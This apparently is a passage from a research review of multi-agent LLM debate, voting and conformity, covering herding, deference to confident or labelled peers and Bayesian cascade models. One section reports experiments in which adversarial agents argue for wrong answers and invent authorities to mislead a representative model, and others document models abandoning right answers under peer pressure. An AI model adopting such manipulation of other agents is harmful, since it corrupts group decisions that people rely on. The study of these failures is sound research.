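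Voting can make a group more accurate than any one of its members. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, at least three of them are right 68.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that a vote among independent agents becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if the right answer is more likely than any other. But if a wrong answer is the most likely, a larger group will choose it more reliably.

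Debate can slightly reduce the benefit of voting. If all five agents start with counts of 3 and 2 and add the same five answers to them, those answers shift every agent in the same direction, whether right or wrong. A vote after one such round is right 66.7% of the time, although each agent is still right 60% of the time on average.

### What the martingale result assumes

The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This condition holds when identical agents all see one another's answers, but it can fail when the agents are different models or when each sees only its neighbours in a line or ring.

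The model also gives every answer the same weight and ignores the reasoning that comes with it. If agents could tell a sound argument from a faulty one, right answers would gain more support than wrong ones and the average belief would rise. Giving more weight to confident agents would also improve or worsen the result. And the model treats a repeated answer as new evidence in every round, which a careful reasoner would not do.

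Individual agents' accuracy stayed roughly constant across rounds on most question sets. On formal logic, however, the average Qwen agent's accuracy fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. On arithmetic, the average agent was right 54.0% of the time in round 1, compared with 81.4% for a single Qwen agent outside a debate. This suggests that most of the loss came with the first exchange, before accuracy leveled off.

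Choi and colleagues also tested how much debate could improve if agents kept their right answers. They fixed an agent's answer permanently once it was right, which is possible only when the experimenter knows the solution. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. A more practical rule, under which an agent kept any answer that matched the previous majority, raised Qwen's average over all seven sets after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from a vote without debate.

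Hu and colleagues (2025), by contrast, prove that debate can beat voting. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that this result is compatible with Choi and colleagues' result. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent's first response fits the truth better than it fits any false alternative, so the other agents can learn more from it than from an ordinary vote. In Choi and colleagues' model, a right response has no such advantage. The two models therefore differ on whether agents can recognise a right answer when they read one, which is a question for experiments.

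### Asking again without peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of peers from the effect of a second attempt. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions, and 1,040 of these went on to the next stage, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each agent then answered again in three separate conversations, all starting from the same first answer. In the first, a control, the agent was simply asked again. In the second it saw the answers of its four peers, and in the third it saw both their answers and their reasoning.

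In the re-ask control, the answer changed in 37.0% of the pairs. In 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs where it did not change, the agent adopted a peer's answer when it saw its peers' answers. Of these 960 adoptions, 295 were harmful, 349 were beneficial, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 pairs, the agent adopted a peer's answer only when it also saw its peers' reasoning. Harmful revisions slightly outnumbered beneficial ones in this group, by 166 to 146.

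The 29.3% probably includes some changes that the peers did not cause. An agent that kept its answer in one re-ask might have changed it in another and matched a peer's answer by chance. The total rate of change rose by only 9.9 points, from 37.0% to 46.9%, when the agents saw their peers' answers.

The 37.0% rate is also specific to the model and questions tested. The questions were ones on which copies of the same model had already disagreed, so its answers were bound to be unstable. Under the same control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer (47.8%) when it saw its peers. The rate also depends on how the instruction is worded. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A re-ask control therefore has to use the same model, the same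 questions and nearly the same instruction as the debate it checks.

Hao and colleagues also compared the accuracy of each condition and the number of tokens it used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Condition | Accuracy of individual agents on disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote on all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
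| Asked again without peers | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Shown peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Shown peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The full debate used 57% more tokens than the re-ask control and produced the same vote accuracy. Compared with the control, it corrected 107 wrong majorities and made 107 right ones wrong. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed a 1.1-point improvement to the exchange, although the agents could have achieved it alone.

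Individual agents became more accurate when they saw their peers' answers, but the earlier example shows how this can happen without helping the group. Suppose five agents are each right 60% of the time, and all of them then adopt the majority's answer. Each agent is now right 68.3% of the time, which is how often the majority was already right before any agent changed its answer.

### Whether right answers attract more agents than wrong ones

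The same experiment offers evidence on whether agents can recognise a right answer. Among the pairs that had been stable in the control, Hao and colleagues compared agents that were right at first with agents that were wrong at first and had at least one right peer, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own first answer. After seeing only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents adopted the right answer, while 24.4% of the right agents adopted a wrong one, a difference that the martingale model does not allow. The agents may have recognised the right answers, or wrong agents may tend to be less sure and give up their answers more easily.

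The advantage was too small to help a right answer with little support. In a further test with 250 questions, Hao and colleagues showed agents that were wrong scripted answers from four peers. The agents ended up right in 14.0% of cases when one peer gave the right answer and the other three shared a wrong one, 61.2% when two peers were right, and 89.2% when three were. In the real debates, 49.2% of the wrong but stable agents had no right peer, and only 11.3% faced a right majority.

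Reducing conformity did not detectably change accuracy in an experiment by Hao and colleagues. They added a prompt encouraging independence to the fifth of all pairs in which the agent seemed most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful revisions fell by 1.4 points, but beneficial ones fell by 2.1 points. The prompt made the agents less responsive to their peers in general, without making them better at judging whom to follow.

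### A task where debate helped

Debate raised accuracy much more in an experiment in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). The agents solved puzzles in which each character makes a statement. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either, and the solver has to work out who is who. Three agents each proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and could change their view of each character after discussing it. A final vote settled each character's role, and a separate model, such as GPT-5, broke ties.

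On puzzles with four characters, the vote was fully correct in 17.3% of cases before the debate and 69.3% after it. On puzzles with eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Voting cannot explain these gains, since the figures before and after the debate both come from votes.

However, reconsideration alone might explain this result. The agents debated each puzzle one character at a time and could revise their answers at each step, but Wu and colleagues did not test agents that took the same steps alone. The tie-breaker may also have solved some puzzles that the agents could not. These puzzles are also well suited to debate, because an agent can check whether a proposed role contradicts the statements, whereas it has no such check for answers to questions about everyday knowledge.

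The agents differed greatly in how well they resisted a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right role in 34.4% of the cases where it started in a wrong majority, compared with 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and only 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of the teams. Agents that started in a right majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but of the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, it had the strongest link to a correct final solution. The accuracy of the first proposals also strongly predicted success, while a second full pass through the puzzle made no significant difference.

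### What peers' messages do to an answer

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a re-ask control throughout. They tested groups of three copies of the same small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). In the control, called reflection, each agent saw the same question and its own last answer for the same number of rounds as in the debate, but nothing from its peers.

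To find out when agents that change their answers make up their minds, researchers forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing anything. Among the Qwen agents that went on to change their answers in debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answers in reflection. The gap was similar in Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%) and smaller in Llama (52.4% against 35.4%). The argument an agent writes after reading its peers is therefore often not what led it to the new answer, so a debate transcript is a poor guide to why agents agreed.

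Peers' reasoning still influenced an agent that read it. For Qwen, a message with only the peers' final answers multiplied the odds of the peers' answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, while a message with only their reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. The reasoning often reveals the answer too, so this comparison does not cleanly separate the effect of the peers' arguments from the effect of seeing their answer.

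Batra and colleagues also swapped the labels on two responses without changing their words, so that an agent read a peer's text as its own earlier opinion and its own text as a peer's. The swap shifted the odds between the two answers towards the one labelled as the agent's own, by a factor of 2.1 in Qwen, 3.0 in Llama and 3.7 in Gemma. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. If copying depended only on which words were in the prompt, the label would not have mattered, so in-context copying cannot be the whole explanation in these models.

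### How many independent opinions remain

Debate was slightly more accurate than a vote among the agents' first answers, by 1.2 points in Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points in Llama, though the Llama gain could be chance. But all three agents in a group agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points in Qwen, 3.6 in Gemma and 7.4 in Llama.

Majority voting works because different agents make different mistakes. Batra and colleagues expressed what is left of this benefit as a number of effective independent voters:

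n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' results on the same question, with each result scored as right or wrong. Three agents are equivalent to three independent voters if ρ is 0, and to one if ρ is 1, because they are then always right or wrong together. On questions where the first answers were not unanimous, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate (ρ of at least 0.90), and to 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection (ρ between about 0.2 and 0.4).

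A group with a low number of effective voters can still decide well. Three agents that always agree count as one voter even if they are nearly always right. But the group loses the information in its disagreements. Between 94% and 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. An observer who sees only the final answers can hardly tell whether the agents agreed from the start or were split at first.

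The agents had the same number of attempts in debate and reflection, but agreed far more often in debate, when they could see each other's answers. This gap is direct evidence of herding. It is not evidence of an information cascade, which would also require each agent to have good reason to set its own evidence aside. It also does not mean that the better argument won. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

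When people see each other's hints as well as their choices, they settle on the correct option. Agents in a debate similarly share their reasoning as well as their answers, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so three explanations from them may contain little more evidence than one. The answers the agents gave before reading each other's are therefore a better guide to how far to trust the group than its final agreement, though even those answers are not fully independent.

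## Deference to confident, expert and familiar agents

When its peers disagree, an agent that knows which of them to trust can do better than one that only counts how many give each answer. Its prompt may contain clues, such as a peer's job title, stated confidence, earlier answers or arguments. Several experiments varied these clues to see which peers a model follows.

### Doubt about its own answer

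Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, paired GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, with one scripted peer on six sets of multiple-choice questions, three factual and three about opinions or social situations. They first recorded the probability the model gave to each option, then used these probabilities to choose the peer's answer. The model changed its answer on 48% of questions when the peer named its second choice, 29% when the peer named its least likely option, and 3% when the peer agreed with it.

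The model changed its answer most often when it had low confidence in that answer and had given the peer's answer a high probability. Cho and colleagues call this probability the peer's "perceived confidence", but the peer never stated its confidence. The experiment therefore shows that the model switches to answers it already rated as plausible, as other models did in the tests with scripted peers. It does not show that the model follows peers that sound confident.

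Descriptions of the peer had smaller effects. The peer always named the model's second choice, and GPT-4o mini changed its answer on 51% of questions when the peer was described as having a graduate degree and 46% when it was described as having a high school diploma. The rates were 54% for a peer described as an employer and 52% for one described as an employee. On the two question sets that cover academic subjects, the model changed 55% of its answers when the peer was described as an expert in the question's subject and 48% when it was described as an expert in another subject.

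On MMLU-Pro, the exam questions, a peer with no description changed 51% of answers. Describing the peer as having a graduate degree made little difference (50%), but describing it as having a high school diploma lowered the rate to 44%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, describing the peer as either an employee or an employer raised the rate from 58% to 71%. A description can evidently change an answer even when it doesn't mention the peer's ability.

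On factual questions, peers' reasons influenced the model more than their titles did. In a version with several peers, the model changed 30% of its answers to these questions when the peers explained themselves, and 21% to 22% when the prompt reported only their answers. On opinion questions, explanations made little difference. Explanations also made the model less sensitive to how many peers were on each side.

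### Ability that shows only in the argument

A more capable agent may be more persuasive even if the prompt doesn't identify it as more capable. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated more than 2,500 debates on five contentious topics. Agents that started out neutral tended to move toward the side with more agents or the side with more intelligent ones. These topics have no agreed answer, so the debates cannot show whether the neutral agents were right to follow the more capable side.

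In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a representative agent questions with right answers. The representative read the answers and reasons of five peers, then made the final decision. Zero to five of the peers were adversaries, prompted to argue for a particular wrong option and to invent authorities if necessary. The others tried to answer correctly.

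On 200 social science questions, GPT-4o was right 72.8% of the time alone and 75.0% with five honest peers. Its accuracy fell to 66.0% with three adversaries and 41.5% with five. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was also vulnerable. On questions about gender where the right answer was "unknown" because the text gave too little information, its accuracy fell from 97.5% with honest peers to 21.5% with five adversaries. Where the text did give the answer, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 58.2%.

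Part of this loss may occur because the representative was following instructions. The prompt contained an instruction to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", and the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, included one to combine the peers' views into one conclusion. If all five peers agree on a wrong answer, a representative that follows these instructions literally will give that answer too.

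The adversaries received the same instructions whichever model played them, so the instructions affect the comparison of ability less. With three adversaries on MMLU-Pro, a Qwen2.5-7B representative was right 29.9% of the time against copies of itself and 22.6% against the larger Qwen2.5-14B. A Qwen2.5-14B representative was right 31.3% of the time against copies of itself and 37.4% against the smaller model.

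But an adversary's general ability does not fully explain its influence. GPT-4o is a stronger model than Qwen2.5-14B, yet it misled both Qwen models less. Ko and colleagues suggest that agents find arguments from their own model family more persuasive. However, Gemma3-12B, which is from another family, also had a larger effect than GPT-4o, lowering the smaller Qwen model's accuracy to 22.2%. Perhaps GPT-4o was worse at defending an answer it could identify as wrong.

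Longer arguments also helped a lone adversary. When the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points of accuracy on questions whose text gave the answer, but almost none on questions where the right answer was "unknown". The longer argument also contained more claims, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

Three adversaries that presented themselves as credible experts, or that cited data and logic, made Qwen2.5-14B less accurate on MMLU-Pro than three that argued neutrally. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was no easier to mislead with these styles, and occasionally did slightly better. The larger model may have detected signs of expertise that the smaller one missed, but an adversary can easily fake those signs.

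### A record of agreement

An agent's past answers should be harder to fake than a confident tone. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) varied peers' past answers using KAIROS, a benchmark of 3,000 questions that imitates a quiz contest. The model first answers each question alone. It then sees earlier rounds, in which its peers agreed with it 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, followed by their answers to the current question.

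This percentage, which Song and colleagues call the peers' trust level, measures how often the peers agreed with the model, not how accurate they were. A peer that had repeated all the model's mistakes would have a trust level of 100%. In BenchForm's trust protocol, by contrast, the peers had answered the earlier rounds correctly. KAIROS is better suited to testing whether a model favours peers that have agreed with it than to testing whether it can recognise reliable ones.

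The benchmark's two main measures are utility (the beneficial revision rate) and resistance (1 minus the harmful revision rate). The five models tested typically lost more right answers than they gained through corrections.

The design makes this result likely even for a model that treats good and bad advice alike. Each peer picks at random from three answers, the model's own and two alternatives. When the model is right, both alternatives are wrong, so a peer gives a wrong answer two times in three. When the model is wrong, only one alternative is right, so a peer gives the right answer one time in three.

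Song and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for right answers given in the presence of peers. This training produced the best overall accuracy but widened the gap between a model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with peers. The models had become better at answering questions but not at deciding when to listen to their peers.

### Group labels, credentials and a lone ally

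Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether models favour peers from their own group in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one in 13.3% of cases on average. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, switched in 40.8% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 16.9%.

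The experimenters then grouped the model and its peers in three ways. The first was arbitrary, with the model in Group Blue and its peers in either Group Blue or Group Green. The second separated AI assistants from human participants, and the third separated the model's own family from GPT models. Averaged over the three, conformity was 16.7% when the peers who answered wrongly belonged to the model's group and 7.6% when they belonged to the other group.

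Meaningless colour labels produced the widest gap, with models conforming to Blue peers in 16.4% of cases and to Green peers in 4.2%. Models followed AI peers in 17.4% of cases and human peers in 11.8%. The rate for human peers did not differ significantly from the 13.3% rate without labels.

Soffer and colleagues also introduced an ally, a peer who gave the right answer. In one of Asch's experiments, a single ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For the models, the effect depended on the ally's group:

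| Group of the wrong majority | Ally who gives the right answer | Conformity without reasoning | Conformity with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Model's own group | None | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Model's own group | From the model's group | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Model's own group | From the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Other group | None | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Other group | From the model's group | 5.2% | 3.9% |
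| Other group | From the other group | 8.3% | 5.3% |

An ally from the majority's own group made no significant difference. An ally from the other group made the models more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group, even though the ally had given the right answer. Showing both group labels may have made the division between the groups more prominent.

Earlier results on allies are mixed. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024) found that agents in a minority usually adopted the majority's view even when another agent shared their dissent. In Bellina and colleagues' picture tests, however, conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the peers were right. Neither experiment varied the group labels of the majority and the ally in this way.

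In the condition without labels, step-by-step reasoning halved conformity. It also removed most of the group effects, though an ally from the model's own group still helped against a majority from the other group. Many current models reason by default, so the larger figures without reasoning probably apply best to models that answer immediately, which companies may still use to save money.

In a separate test, the prompt labeled peers as safety-aligned or not and didn't state the model's own status. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the wrong majority was labeled safety-aligned and fell to 6.2% when it was labeled as not safety-aligned. These effects were larger than the average effect of peers belonging to the model's own group or a different one, although a safety label is weak evidence of the ability to solve a logic puzzle.

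### When it pays to follow confidence

Following a peer is reasonable when the peer is more likely to be right. Suppose a question has two options and an agent is 70% sure of its answer. If a peer who is right 60% of the time disagrees, and its errors are independent of the agent's, the agent's confidence should fall to 61% and it should keep its answer. If the peer is right 90% of the time, the agent's confidence should fall to 21% and it should switch.

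Agents rarely know each other's accuracy, but they can state how confident they are. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when more confident peers get more weight. It modifies the model in *Debate or Vote*, where each answer an agent receives adds one to a count and the average belief in the right answer never changes. In the modified model, each answer adds its stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1.

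Let a be an agent's count for the right answer, S its total count and p = a/S its belief in the right answer. Let W be the total confidence of the incoming answers, and C the part of it that belongs to right answers. The new belief is:

p′ = (a + C) / (S + W)

This can be rewritten as a weighted average:

p′ = [S / (S + W)] × p + [W / (S + W)] × (C / W)

The new belief therefore lies between the old belief p and C/W, the share of total confidence behind the right answer. Each peer is right with probability p, so if peers are more confident when they are right, C/W should be above p on average, and the belief tends to rise.

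The published proof has a gap at this last step. It treats the average of C/W as the average of C divided by the average of W, and the two can differ. The conclusion still holds if the peers answer independently in each round and their accuracy never falls as their stated confidence rises. To see why, write the change in belief as a sum with one term for each peer:

p′ − p = sum of w(r − p) / (S + W)

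Here w is the peer's confidence, and r is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if wrong. Without the weights, the terms r − p would average zero. A peer's weight, w/(S + W), grows with its confidence. Since more confident answers are at least as likely to be right, the positive terms get at least as much weight on average as the negative ones.

For example, suppose an agent again starts with counts of 3 and 2, which give it a belief of 0.6. Its one peer is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.4 when wrong. The agent's belief rises to 3.8/5.8 when the peer is right and falls to 3/5.4 when the peer is wrong, for an average of 0.615. If the peer instead states a confidence of 0.4 when right and 0.8 when wrong, the average falls to 0.585.

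One confidently wrong peer can also outweigh a correct majority. Suppose two peers give the same agent the right answer with confidence 0.3 each, and a third gives it the wrong answer with confidence 0.9. Counting the answers equally would raise the agent's belief in the right answer from 0.6 to 5/8, or 0.625, but weighting them by confidence lowers it to 3.6/6.5, or 0.554. If the three peers keep repeating their messages, this belief falls below one half after the fourth round, although the agent has received no new evidence.

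This can happen even if confidence tracks correctness in general, because the theorem only concerns averages. Confidence may also track correctness poorly. Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on difficult questions and calculated how often a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Random confidence would score 50%. The original models scored 57.6% and 64.4%, and training them to state their confidence more accurately raised the scores to 75.4% and 76.3%.

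After further training in how to use each other's confidence, five copies of Qwen scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than a simple vote across six sets of questions. For five copies of Llama, the difference ranged from 0.1 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The training also rewarded right answers, so the benefit did not come from confidence alone. In a comparison that used a varied selection of first answers, agents trained to combine answers with confidence scores were more accurate on most sets than agents trained to do so without them, by up to 5.2 points.

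Confidence can also grow during a debate without much justification. In one example, five Llama agents had to name the Moon's phase when it sets at noon. They split between three answers, and each stated a confidence of 2 or 3 out of 10. After reading the others' responses, one agent switched to the right answer, third quarter, and raised its confidence to 8, although its reasoning still included the false claim that the Moon must be fully lit. Other agents would see the 8 in the next round and could mistake it for independent evidence.

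### Evidence, authority or repetition

Treating peers' answers as evidence explains much of this behaviour. A model that does so should change its mind more readily when it is unsure, when the peer's answer is plausible and when the peer gives good reasons. The effect of colours is harder to explain, because membership of Group Green is not evidence of accuracy. The ally's effect is harder still to explain, because although a model might reasonably ignore a right answer from an untrustworthy peer, that answer should make the wrong one more attractive only if such peers are usually wrong. The prompt does not suggest that Green is a rival team trying to mislead the model, though a model might infer this.

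Sycophancy could explain why models defer to employers, experts and credentialed peers. But if models learned to defer from being trained to please people, they should follow human peers more than AI ones, and Soffer and colleagues found the opposite. They point out that humans were also the only outside group whose opinions the models did not significantly discount, which could be a trace of that training. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini changed 55% of its answers to MMLU-Pro questions whether it was told to be agreeable or stubborn. Like the failure of the payoff prompt in Wynn and colleagues' debates, this is only weak evidence against sycophancy as the explanation.

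In-context copying cannot explain why the same wrong answer has different effects under different labels. It could explain part of the effect that remains without labels, and some of the influence of longer arguments, which add more text supporting the wrong option to the prompt. Measuring how much a label adds requires comparing it with a case where the same answer appears in the prompt without anyone asserting it. Hu and Qu made this comparison for a panel of experts.

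An agent may follow a peer labeled "expert" more often because it infers that the peer is more likely to be right, or because it defers to the peer's authority. The label implies both knowledge and authority, so even a large increase in how often the agent follows the peer does not support one explanation over the other.

Two of Cho and colleagues' comparisons partly separate the effect of a peer's knowledge from that of its authority. Replacing "employee" with "employer" changes the peer's rank but gives no information about its knowledge, and it raised the share of changed answers by only 2 percentage points. The other comparison varied an expert's subject while keeping the title. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o mini changed 72% of its answers for an expert in the right subject and 46% for an expert in the wrong one. These results suggest that agents infer how likely the peer is to be right rather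 than simply deferring to authority, although a deferential agent could also have learned to defer to experts only within their field.

A clearer test would set rank against accuracy. The prompt could describe a junior employee who got 95 of the last 100 questions right and a director who got 55 right, and have them disagree. An agent that treats answers as evidence should follow the employee, while one that defers to authority should follow the director. None of these experiments made this comparison.

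## First explanation: the agent infers from what others say

An agent that treats its peers' answers as evidence should follow them only as far as their accuracy warrants. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, determines how far that is. An experimenter who states each peer's accuracy can therefore compare a model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives. Most scripted-peer tests do not allow this comparison because their prompts do not state the peers' accuracy.

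### What one vote is worth

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. The agent has a private signal, a clue that only it can see, which points to the right answer with probability q. Each peer has a separate signal of the same quality and names the answer it points to. Every signal or vote for A multiplies the odds of A by q/(1 − q), and every one for B divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so:

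ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (votes for A − votes for B) × ln(q / (1 − q))

The quantity on the left is the log-odds of A. The agent's own signal counts as one vote, exactly like a peer's.

If q is 2/3, each vote doubles the odds of the answer it names, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds. If an agent's own signal points to B and one peer names A, the two cancel out and A has a probability of 50%. Two peers naming A raise it to 67%, and three to 80%. With three peers, the probability would be 60% if the peers and the agent's own signal were each right only 55% of the time, and 99% if they were each right 90% of the time.

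A is the better choice whichever of these accuracies the three peers have. A model's choice alone therefore shows little about how it weighs evidence, but its confidence should rise with q.

### Why a lead of two starts a cascade

This calculation assumes that the peers answered separately. When people choose in turn, as Ann, Bob and Carol did in the cascade example, a choice may reflect more than one person's hint. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that the best strategy depends only on how far one option leads the other among the earlier choices. People follow their own hint unless it conflicts with the leading option. If the two conflict, they toss a coin when the lead is one and choose the leading option when the lead is two or more.

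When q = 2/3, two earlier adoptions are enough to outweigh an unfavourable hint. Ann's adoption reveals that her hint was favourable, which makes the odds 2 to 1 that adopting is right. Bob's adoption is weaker evidence, because he may have had an unfavourable hint and tossed a coin. He follows Ann with probability 5/6 if adopting is right and 2/3 if it is wrong, so his choice multiplies the odds by only 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. If Carol's own hint is unfavourable, it halves the odds to 1.25 to 1, a 56% chance that adopting is right, so she still adopts.

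Carol's choice no longer depends on her hint, so it doesn't change the odds, and neither does any choice after hers. When a hundred people have adopted in a row, the odds are still 2.5 to 1. A newcomer who mistook just the first ten choices for independent votes would put the odds at 1,024 to 1.

The probability that a cascade settles on the right option is:

P(correct cascade) = q(q + 1) / [2(1 − q + q²)]

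For q = 2/3, 71.4% of cascades are correct, barely better than the 66.7% that each person could achieve alone. But pooling the hints of a long line of people would make the answer almost certain. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that overconfidence can help. If Bob overrates his own hint, he follows it instead of tossing a coin, and his choice then reveals it to everyone else. If everybody in Bob's position did this, 80% of cascades would be correct.

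Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, which may also weaken cascades. *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) simulates agents that make a weighted random choice instead of always taking the more likely option, and that allow for earlier agents they did not see. Unseen predecessors delayed the cascades, and some lines of agents never formed one. Later agents can still learn from a random choice if it leans toward the chooser's own hint.

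### Peers that make the same mistakes

Votes are also worth less if the voters tend to be wrong together. The formula that Batra and colleagues used for three debating agents extends to any number n of peers. If r is the correlation between any two peers' results, the average result varies (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times as much as a single one, compared with 1/n times for independent peers. The number of effective independent voters is therefore:

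n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For example, suppose an agent is 80% sure of B, and six peers, each right two times in three, all name A. If the peers' errors are independent, their votes multiply the odds of A by 64. The agent's own odds were 4 to 1 in favor of B, so it should switch to A with 94% confidence. If the correlation r between the peers' errors is 0.5, their votes count as only about 1.7 independent votes and multiply the odds of A by 3.3. A then has a probability of 45%, so the agent should keep its answer. At this correlation, no number of peers would count as more than two independent votes.

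The formula is only a rule of thumb, because the right discount depends on how the peers come to share their errors. Suppose all six repeat a single answer half of the time and answer independently the other half. The correlation is again 0.5, but the exact odds in favor of their unanimous answer are only 2.25 to 1.

An agent should give much less weight to agreement among copies of one model than to agreement among independent peers, since Batra and colleagues measured correlations of at least 0.90 after a long debate. Researchers who script the peers' answers rarely tell the model whether the peers worked separately. Switching to the peers' answer can therefore be sensible or credulous, depending on what the model assumes about them.

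### Nine models that knew the odds

In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that stated how accurate each source was. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

In the medical scenario, the model acts as a clinician who must decide between appendicitis and sigmoid diverticulitis, which are equally likely at first. It learns one symptom, either vomiting or abdominal pain. Vomiting indicates appendicitis with a probability of 66.7%, and abdominal pain indicates diverticulitis with the same probability. The model then reads the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, human or AI, who are each right 66.7% of the time. After reasoning step by step, it gives a diagnosis and a confidence between 50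 and 100.

In the legal scenario, the model predicts acquittal or conviction, and every source is 55% accurate. In the investment scenario, it judges whether a start-up suits venture capital or a conservative investment, and the sources are 70% accurate. Each model went through the 52 cases in each scenario three times.

Some combinations of evidence favoured one answer more strongly than others. The models' average confidence in the likelier answer followed the correct probability closely:

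| Scenario | Correct probability of the likelier answer | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55%, 60%, 65% | 57%, 61%, 68% |
| Medical | 67%, 80%, 89% | 66%, 77%, 86% |
| Investment | 70%, 84%, 93% | 63%, 78%, 87% |

The models also chose the likelier answer in 85% to 94% of cases when the evidence was weakest, and in nearly all cases when it was stronger. Copying would not produce this pattern, because the peers' diagnoses have the same form whether the prompt gives their accuracy as 55% or 70%. These results show that models can weigh peers as evidence when the prompt supplies the figures and tells them to reason, as in a statistics exercise, but they may not do so when six strangers write "I go with (B)".

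Zhong and colleagues then estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 means that a source moved the log-odds exactly as far as Bayes' rule requires. In the medical and investment scenarios, every weight was below 1, so the models updated too little on all their evidence. In the legal scenario, the weight was 0.81 for the private signal, but 1.553 for human peers and 1.556 for AI peers.

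Zhong and colleagues interpret these high weights as something like normative influence. On their account, models weigh evidence analytically when it is fairly reliable and rely on the group when it is not, as people may do under social pressure. Zhong and colleagues also looked at cases where the private signal and the peers cancelled out exactly. The models sided with their private signal in 61% of these cases in the investment scenario, 54% in the medical one and 40% in the legal one. Bayes' rule favors neither side in these cases, so the models' leaning toward peers in the legal scenario did not reduce their accuracy.

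### Social pressure or vote counting

A model with no social motive could also produce a high weight at 55%. Suppose that it ignores the stated accuracy and moves its log-odds by a fixed amount k for every vote. Its estimated weight would then be:

weight = k / ln(q / (1 − q))

The denominator is 0.69 when q is 2/3 and 0.20 when q is 0.55, so the weight would be about 3.5 times as high in the legal scenario as in the medical one, even though the model treated every vote the same way.

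If vote counting were the whole explanation, it would have to fit the private signals too. The table shows the weights it predicts, with k chosen to match the medical scenario:

| Scenario | Stated accuracy | Private signal, estimated | Private signal, if only counting | Peers, estimated | Peers, if only counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.96 | 1.55 | 2.29 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
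| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Vote counting predicts the weight of the private signals badly. That weight should have more than tripled between the medical and legal scenarios, but it rose by a factor of only 1.4. In the investment scenario it should have fallen, but it rose. The prediction for peers is roughly half right, since their weight was 2.3 times as high in the legal scenario as in the medical one.

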